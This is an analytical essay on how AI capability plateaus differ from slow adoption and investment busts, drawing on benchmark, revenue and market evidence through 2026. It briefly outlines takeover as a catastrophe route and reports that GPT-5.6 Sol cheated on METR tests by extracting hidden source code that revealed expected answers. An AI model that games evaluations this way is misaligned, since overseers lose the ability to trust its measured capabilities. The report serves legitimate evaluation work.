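# How AI capability plateaus differ from slow adoption and investment busts

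## Four different slowdowns and the argument that merges them

A slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) can mean four things: the best systems stop improving, people and firms are slow to adopt them, the companies that sell AI earn less than they hoped, or investors stop funding more of it. In public debate, people often call all four "the AI slowdown" or "the bubble". This confusion does the most harm in the debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because some people conclude from disappointing sales or share prices that AI is no longer dangerous.

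Frontier capability is what the most capable existing AI systems can do, whether or not their developers have released them. A capability plateau is a lasting halt, or near halt, in the growth of frontier capability. Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of AI into regular use by people, firms and governments, including the changes to work that make it useful. An investment bust is a steep fall in AI share prices and in the money available for AI, whatever its cause.

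The phrase "whatever its cause" matters because the more popular word, "bubble", already implies a cause. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. A bust can follow a bubble, but it can also follow a rise in interest rates that makes soundly priced companies worth less.

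### From research to data centres and back

The chain begins with researchers, who find a new method, such as a way to train a language model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. A developer then uses compute, the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running AI systems, to turn the method into a model. Engineers build the model into a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool. People try the product, some keep using it, and a few organisations rearrange their work around it. Their payments are the developer's revenue. Investors set share prices and the terms on which AI companies can borrow, based on that revenue and their guesses about future revenue. Companies put their earnings and the money they have raised into capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The new chips supply compute for the next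 round of research.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor described the early part of this chain in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity. They divide a technology's development into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, gives a legal example of these stages. Creating the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion.

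In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits the process more finely into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, with a different measure for each. Benchmarks (standard tests) measure methods. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation. He also lists what slows each step. Researchers crowd into the same ideas, products are less reliable than the models' test scores suggest, users need time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms change even more slowly. The table extends his scheme to the financial links.

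| Link in the chain | Slowdown at this link | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and models | Capability plateau | Benchmarks and other tests of what systems can do |
| Products, early use, adaptation | Slow adoption | Uplift studies, surveys of use, economic indicators |
| Revenue | Disappointing revenue | Company accounts |
| Share prices, credit, capital expenditure | Investment bust | Market prices, borrowing costs, spending plans |

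Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road. If he is right, slow adoption would itself hold capability back. The argument has some force for tasks that developers cannot reproduce in a lab, but much less for programming or mathematics, where a model can practise on problems that a computer checks.

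The other connection skips the middle of the chain, because a developer can use a new model for its own research without selling it to anyone. Surveys of firms and revenue figures don't capture this internal deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when someone develops it. Under their claim, a model that does its developer's research is already deployed, even though it has no customers. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI policy written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht warns that focusing on products hides some of the most substantial risks, and gives internal deployment as the example.

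### The merged argument

Discussion of AI catastrophe centres on three routes. In racing, rival developers or states cut safety work to stay ahead of one another. In misuse, people use AI to do great harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. In takeover, AI systems take control from humans and keep it.

The argument that a slowdown has closed these routes goes as follows:

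1. Adoption, revenue or AI share prices have disappointed.
2. So frontier capability has stalled.
3. Every route from AI to catastrophe needs capability beyond what exists today.
4. So the danger has passed.

Few people state this argument in full. It usually appears in parts, often as a question. Leicht reports that after GPT-5 policymakers were already asking whether the model was a flop and what that meant for AI. He expects a market correction to give an excuse to anyone who wants to dismiss safety policy, since the case for such policy often rests on a belief in fast progress. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a related but more careful argument, asking people who expect human-level AI soon to go back to basics and rethink. It doesn't rely on finance alone, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord on how much computing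 another large jump through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would take. Ord's point is evidence about methods and models, and its strength doesn't depend on the price of AI shares.

Premise 1 will be true in some years and false in others, and anyone can check it against company accounts and market prices. The premises that need testing are 2 and 3.

Premise 2 depends on the unstated assumption that adoption, revenue and share prices would not have disappointed if capability had kept rising. But each step between the model and the share price can fail for other reasons. The product may be unreliable. Customers may like it but fail to reorganise around it, or a price war may pass the gains to them. Shares can even fall because capability is rising. In September 2026 technology shares dropped after AI executives called for slower development of the technology, as CBS News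 reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The executives' call suggests that development had not stopped. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the larger fall of November 2026 as a judgement on how companies finance AI.

Premise 3 is central to the plateau argument, the view that stalled capability would block every route to catastrophe. Whether it holds depends on the level at which capability stalls, because a plateau doesn't remove existing systems. In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), the editor Shakeel Hashim recalls doubting the common claim that AI would transform society even if development stopped immediately. He changed his mind because of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that could work alone for long periods. He was writing about the economy, but the point also applies to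 harm. If a system can already help someone break into a hospital's network, it can still do so after progress halts. Takeover probably demands more of an AI system than a single break-in does, so a plateau might block it, but premise 3 has to hold for every route.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay people often cite for the calm view, do not make the merged argument. They called it strange that interest in their work surged after GPT-5 disappointed some users. Their framework predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so in their view neither one poor release nor one breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Their confidence about safety rests on a separate claim, that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. Plenty of researchers think that claim is wrong, and it may be, but it does not depend on premise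 2.

### The same error in reverse

The opposite inference is just as weak. Growing revenue or a record year of data-centre building does not prove that frontier capability is climbing, or that the danger is growing with it. People who sell AI have an obvious motive to reason this way, but people who fear it do so too. Leicht observes that advocates of policy for advanced AI have used the grandest readings of investment figures, alongside test results, to persuade politicians that AI is a big deal. If investment collapses, anyone who cited its growth as proof will find it awkward to argue that the collapse is irrelevant.

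Revenue can grow for years while capability stands still, because people usually use existing systems for less than those systems could do. Closing this gap, called a capability overhang, brings in money without any new ability. The release of GPT-5 is a small example. Models that reason step by step had been available for nearly a year by then. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan cited an admission by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had used them on a given day. GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. An analyst who saw only the usage figures might have inferred a leap in ability, when most of the change was in how the model was selected.

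Revenue further up the supply chain is even harder to interpret. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, attributes memory-chip makers' trillion-dollar valuations in mid-2026 to "humongous price hikes". A shortage raises a seller's income whether or not anyone does something new with the chips. Croucher notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its own support.

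Share valuations and building plans are even less directly tied to what models can do, since they are bets on the future. By Transformer's figures, OpenAI was reportedly raising money around the start of 2026 at a valuation of $830 billion, about forty times its annualised revenue, so most of that price rested on expectations. Investors can also fund expectations that contradict one another. In Leicht's example, investors in 2025 were paying for data centres for a future in which a few countries run AI services for the whole world, and also for one in which every country insists on running its own. Both cannot happen in full, so some of that construction will turn out to have been a mistake even if AI progresses exactly as its builders hope. A data centre is also weak evidence about frontier capability until someone decides what to run in it, because the chips that train a new model can instead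 serve an old one to more customers.

Cahn, who invests in early-stage AI companies, complains that the boom in capital expenditure became known as the "AI trade" although the two "are not the same thing". He has a financial interest in the distinction because he wants AI start-ups to look healthy even as infrastructure shares fall. The distinction is still sound, and it weakens bullish arguments as much as bearish ones.

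### Money as an indicator and as an input

Investment bears on AI progress in two ways, and much of the confusion comes from mixing them up. It reflects what investors believe about the technology, so if they pull out, they may have learned something about it. It also pays for the compute and staff that produce progress, and developers can afford less of both when investors leave.

The two readings apply to different timescales. If investment is treated as an input, a bust this year can slow progress in later years, but it cannot reduce what this year's models can do. Premise 2 is that capability has already stalled, so it depends on the indicator reading. Its defenders often use the input reading instead ("without money there will be no progress"), but that is a forecast, and it requires separate evidence about how long the shortage will last and whom it will affect.

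How good an indicator is a bust? Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

odds of a plateau after a bust = odds before × (chance of a bust if there is a plateau ÷ chance of a bust if there is none)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of a plateau at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a plateau would lead to a bust 90% of the time. If they also think a bust would come 60% of the time without a plateau, because borrowing is high and valuations are stretched, then seeing a bust multiplies the odds of a plateau by 1.5 and raises its chance to only about 27%. If they put the chance of a bust without a plateau at 10%, seeing one multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the chance of a plateau to about 69%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely a bust is when the technology is doing fine. Someone who predicted a bust because they thought models were stalling deserves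 some credit when it arrives, but so does everyone who predicted it because of the debt.

If a collapse in share prices should lower one's estimate of AI progress, then the boom before it should have raised that estimate, by an amount that depends on how often booms happen without progress. It is inconsistent to treat falling prices as informed judgement but dismiss rising prices as mania.

Investment seems to be a poor indicator of AI progress. Leicht writes that it "imperfectly tracks" progress and gives two examples. The market overreacted to DeepSeek R1, a strong and cheap Chinese model whose release in January 2025 sent chip shares down. It underreacted when OpenAI announced the models that introduced step-by-step reasoning, which made it possible to improve results by using more compute on each answer. Investors also see mainly what developers choose to release. Cahn says he sees data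 at least six months before the public market does, a claim that serves his interests but is not implausible. Share prices add little information about a system that has been tested directly.

The input reading is stronger. In an exchange on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one side argues that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment. By contrast, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a crash would probably have affected iPhone technology less. The other side accepts that a large and lasting fall in compute spending would slow capability progress a lot, but adds that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the biggest cloud companies can draw on steady income from other businesses.

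### "Is it a bubble?" and "does it work?"

In the January 2026 Guardian essay *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow predicted an ugly collapse. Michelle Pellon replied that month that he had merged two questions, whether AI investment is a bubble and whether AI systems work, and that answering one does not settle the other.

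Pellon reconstructs his case in five premises. First, technology monopolies depend on expectations of growth. Facebook, for example, lost $240 billion in market value in early 2022 after signs that its growth was slowing. Second, these companies keep expectations high by promoting one craze after another, including cryptocurrency, the metaverse and now AI. Third, AI is therefore the current bubble. Fourth, AI will not replace workers but will turn them into "reverse centaurs", people who mind unreliable machines and take the blame for their errors. Fifth, AI art exists to impress investors. Pellon objects that nothing in the essay connects the first three premises, which are about markets, to the last two, which are about what AI does. She asks the reader to imagine the same systems built on a modest budget without hype, a difference that should not change an assessment of what they can do.

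She is a little hard on Doctorow. He predicts that most of today's models will disappear because, once the money stops, it will not be economical to keep the data centres running. That argument is about finance as an input, and it could hold even for models that work perfectly well. Whether it does depends on running costs and on who buys the data centres after a bankruptcy.

Pellon's historical examples support her distinction. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s drew in about £200 million, half of the country's annual output, and ruined hundreds of companies when it broke in 1847. By 1860 Britain had more than 10,000 miles of working track. The Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value after the dotcom boom, but online sales in the United States rose from $27.6 billion in 2000 to $86.3 billion in 2005. She also lists technologies that attracted enthusiasm and failed, including nuclear-powered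 aircraft, which never entered commercial service, and cold fusion, which other laboratories could not reproduce. Bubbles have formed around both kinds of technology, so a bubble alone does not show whether the technology works. Railways, unlike cold fusion, had been demonstrated before the mania in a way that outsiders could verify.

She does not always follow her own rule in the essay. In discussing what AI can and cannot do, she includes figures on business investment and the share of firms using AI, and she says that a lack of uptake would count against claims of capability. This is a smaller version of premise 2, and low uptake might equally mean that firms had not yet worked out how to use a capable tool. Her direct evidence on capability mostly stops in 2024, so it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, but her distinction does not become outdated in the same way.

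### Temporary and permanent plateaus

Even if the direct evidence showed that frontier capability had stalled, we could conclude that the danger has passed only if the stall were permanent, or at least very long.

AI has stalled before. In a blog essay, Carlos Fenollosa recalls the "AI winters", when grand promises failed, investment stopped, research groups lost their people and progress froze for years. Each winter ended, so an observer in the middle of one could have been right about premise 2 and still badly wrong about what came later.

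Other trends have stopped for much longer. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, mentions two that sceptics of AI progress cite, processors and aircraft speeds, and points out that such comparisons depend on the choice of measure. Both examples show this. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, but chips kept getting more powerful by other means, including the parallel designs on which AI now runs. Airliners fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s, although engineers did build a faster one, Concorde. It worked but, as Pellon notes, could not cover its costs, so airliner speeds levelled off for economic reasons, well below what was technically possible.

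The cause of a stall gives some clue to how long it will last. If money has run out, progress can resume when money returns. If a method has reached its limit, further progress requires a new one, and nobody can schedule its discovery. Jasper Jackson, Transformer's managing editor, thinks it plausible that language models will stay inadequate for some kinds of work and that further progress will need a different architecture. A physical limit on chips or energy could hold for decades. For the first few years, these three kinds of stall would look much the same on a chart of test scores, and a government that dropped its precautions in those years would have to rebuild them after progress had already resumed.

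## How to tell whether frontier capability has stalled

The direct way to tell whether frontier capability has stalled is to give each new AI system the same hard tasks and see whether the results improve. This is difficult in practice because good tests become too easy within months, and the best-known measure has had error margins about as wide as a year of progress.

### What would count as a plateau

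A serious claim of a plateau would be roughly that no developer's best system has improved measurably in at least eighteen months on tests where higher scores are still possible, even though developers have kept up their spending on research and compute.

A test reveals little about progress when models score near zero or near 100%. A claim that frontier capability has stalled also has to cover several developers, because one can stall after losing good staff or botching a training run. If spending has fallen, progress may have stopped only because developers ran out of money.

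Eighteen months is a judgement call, but GPT-4's history shows that a few months would be too short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, according to scores in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scores come from an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still called this the longest run at the top of the index. Epoch AI dates a sharp acceleration to April 2024, so anyone who declared a plateau after ten months without a better model would have done so just before progress sped up.

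A "near halt" also needs a numerical threshold. The term would be fair if the length of task that models can complete went from doubling every four months to doubling every two years. Slowing to a doubling every seven months would only return progress to its average pace before 2025.

### Time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

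METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what follows. A model, equipped with tools, attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating, then fit a curve that relates success to task length:

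chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it, which is usually much less. Success rates can still differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

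Time horizons have been doubling faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, the best measured model was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess already looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours after only two and a half months.

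In November, METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older doubling time of 210 days.

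The main weakness of time-horizon measurements is that they rely on few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks in the suite used for most of 2026, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. The newest models failed few of them. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. Horizons that double every 3.6 months take about thirteen months to grow that much.

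*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong critique, objects that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was plainly better. The objection is right about short periods, but the overlap exaggerates the problem a little because all the models attempt the same tasks. An oddity in the task set therefore tends to shift their estimates together without changing their order. Still, two or three points on this chart, whether disappointing or good, are too few to establish a plateau or an explosion. METR doesn't measure every model, so a gap in the chart may only reflect which models it had time to test.

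Cheating has also become a problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates of the model's time horizon but endorses none of them: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

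Time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models mostly passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024. If anything, this makes later progress more impressive, because doublings came faster even though each had become harder to achieve.

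METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, however, so an exponential curve's good fit so far is very little help in predicting when a plateau might come.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach, combining scores from many tests into one number. For each test it fits an S-shaped curve:

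expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the results. Few models have been run on every test, but the method works because enough tests have models in common. Similarly, an examiner can compare two classes that sat different papers if some pupils sat both. New tests can therefore replace ones that have become too easy without breaking the series.

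The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and found when it launched the index that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The best score rose from about 127 in April 2024 to 150 in October 2025, about 15 points a year, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 that November. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

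METR used the index when Anthropic let it look inside the company in autumn 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capability has grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration looks milder on time horizons, where the doubling time fell from 135 days to about 110. The factor of two therefore deserves some caution, but a plateau looks unlikely on either measure.

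The index has the same flaws as the test scores it combines. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, and some scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective. To counter this, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. It also sees signs that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune to tests more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. No index can measure improvement at something its tests don't cover.

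### Four things that imitate a plateau

The commonest imitation is a test that has run out of hard questions. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, publishes scores on three generations of its test. These rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | no score |
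| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-1 would have seen no progress after June. The right-hand column shows how much that person would have missed.

User ratings flatten for a related reason. On some leaderboards, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that votes split evenly on the 95% of everyday questions both models handle well, and the stronger model wins 90% of votes on the other 5%. It then wins 52% of all votes, which is a lead of about 14 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players and many AI models, and close to a tie. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two expert-sounding answers is correct, or may prefer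 a friendlier style. After GPT-5 came out, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which scores about 20 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

A disappointing product launch is weak evidence of a stall because people judge a new model against the last one and the advertising. GPT-5 scored only three points more than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, but 24 points more than GPT-4. That 24-point gain was over three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers now release models so often that the public sees rapid progress as a series of small improvements.

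Developers may also have better models they have not released. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for months. GPT-5, a different model, came out less than three weeks later, so outsiders who judged the frontier by it were not judging OpenAI's best work. Outsiders rarely have better evidence. Even in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rests on unusually deep access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

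### Two tests that moved

ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored under 1%. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found little change in newer models, reporting 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. But within months, scores had risen from near zero to nearly the maximum.

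Current ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the setup. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. On the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives earlier scores of 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one, and explains that the standard setup allows like-for-like comparison between companies. The adapted score is the relevant measure of what the best existing systems can do, since people can build and use that system. The standard score is a safer measure of how fast scores have risen, because some of the leap to 99.95% in September may reflect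 the new setup.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, so brute force does not explain the result. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It also says that a perfect score does not amount to general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Flat scores on the adapted setup will no longer indicate whether frontier capability has stalled.

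The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that November gives 41.3%. Most of these projects can't be graded automatically, so the rise is some evidence that progress extends beyond programming and mathematics. A score of 41% is also in the range where a test is most informative, because it leaves plenty of room to show either further gains or a stall.

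### The "scaling wall" of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned next flagship model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Larger pre-training runs had driven progress for years, and commentators concluded that AI had stalled.

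The reporting holds up well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137 on Epoch AI's index. But o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, had already scored 142 in December 2024, and o3 reached 147 in April 2025. Gains from pre-training had begun to shrink just as reinforcement learning on top of it became more productive. This new method was already public when the wall stories appeared. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months earlier, in September 2024, and it scored about five points above GPT-4o.

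The commentators mistook a limit on one method for a limit on frontier capability. But they could not easily have seen the acceleration that Epoch AI now dates to April 2024, because a change in a trend shows up only after enough later models have come out.

### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 after two years of anticipation, and many people found it merely fine. Two weeks later Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. His argument went beyond disappointment with GPT-5. He argued that pre-training had produced the large improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but that its returns had then diminished, and that companies had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks. He thought post-training could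 raise test scores and produce somewhat better products, but doubted that it would bring more large leaps. Newport also quoted Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" and said that few companies found 2025's models much more useful than 2024's.

Two White House officials made a stronger version of this argument. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, wrote that forecasts of a rapid take-off had failed, since the leading models were clustering around similar scores. Neither said that progress had stopped. But one modest release cannot disprove a multi-year forecast,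 and developers can stay close to one another while all improving quickly.

Some measurements available that same month indicated the opposite. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that autonomous abilities might be advancing even faster than their long-term trend. Greenblatt's assessment was more mixed and, in hindsight, about right. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, but they had not come close. He saw no very large jump in 2025 but calculated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

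Later results showed that capability had not stalled. The longest measured time horizon rose from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about five hours by the end of 2025 and about a working week by November 2026, an increase of more than fifteenfold. Newport was right that the industry had changed methods and that the new method worked best on particular kinds of task, but he wrongly assumed that refining a model could only bring small improvements.

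### What sceptics can still argue

The best objection today is that progress is uneven. Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, where no computer can check the answer and success may take years to show. Epoch AI also found in July 2026 that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it, and in Hong's trial even the two leaders of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

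The dispute is over how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. The Remote Labor Index suggests that a good deal carries over, but METR's judgement tasks suggest that some important abilities lag far behind. Capability could plateau in one kind of work while it climbs in another, so any claim about whether AI has stalled is too crude unless it specifies the kind of work.

Sceptics also suspect that models have seen the tests, or close copies of them, in training. This certainly inflates some scores, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, has added private material to its index so that developers cannot game it. But leaked questions can create the appearance of steady growth only if the leaks keep getting worse. Leaks also do not explain ARC-AGI-3 scores well, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for scoring.

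The last objection is cost. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's AI100 study concluded that scaling is hitting limits. Rising costs do not mean that progress has stopped, but they make it fragile if it depends on budgets that cannot keep growing. The evidence on returns is mixed. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no sign of strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning is absorbing ever more compute. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend by November 2026, though the forecast extends through 2027.

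## Why adoption lags behind capability

In early 2026, AI spread slowly through American business while the best systems improved quickly. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). METR's longest measured time horizon more than doubled between January and March. This gap has causes in both the models and the organisations that might use them.

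### Unreliable output and the cost of checking it

A business that hands a task to AI usually needs the result to be right nearly every time, so METR's headline time horizon, which is set at 50% success, is a poor guide to what an employer can rely on. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were about five times shorter at 80% success. If that ratio and METR's curve still hold, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about three hours at 90% and twelve minutes at 99%. The 99% figure extrapolates far beyond what the data can support, but it suggests how much delay unreliability alone could cause. The 99% horizon would need seven or eight more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take a little over two years at the recent pace.

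Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a paper that measured the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. Reliability trailed accuracy by a large margin, and on some measures more advanced models were no better. Small changes in naming or data format threw the agents off, and they misjudged their own chances of success. If a system can't tell when a problem is beyond it, it can't ask for help as an employee would, so somebody has to check everything it produces, which is expensive.

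Whether checking is worthwhile comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the model's output is acceptable with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If the person redoes the task whenever the output fails the check, handing it over saves time only when

c + (1 − p) × T < T, which simplifies to c < p × T.

A model that gets an hour-long task right 80% of the time can save a lot of human time if its work is quick to check. If a person spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the failures, the task takes an average of 22 minutes. If the task is a legal brief and the reviewer needs 50 minutes to read every case it cites, the average is 62 minutes, so the firm does better without the model even though the model is equally capable.

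This helps explain why programmers took up AI early, since a computer can test code in seconds. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in August 2025. The formula favors AI in one respect, because it assumes that the check catches every error.

### Liability and regulation

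When an error gets through, someone is held responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to their using AI. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, whatever tool they use, and a better model would not change that.

In medicine, aviation and other fields where mistakes can kill people, regulators and insurers also want a record of safe performance. Building one takes time even if the system is excellent. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. The count may have to restart with each new model, so rapid progress can slow adoption in these fields. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI use in safety-critical areas trails technical ability by decades, partly for such reasons.

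Estimates of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the legal, economic and social factors that determine how soon it happens, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment. A high exposure figure is therefore closer to a measure of capability than to a forecast of adoption.

### Missing data and context

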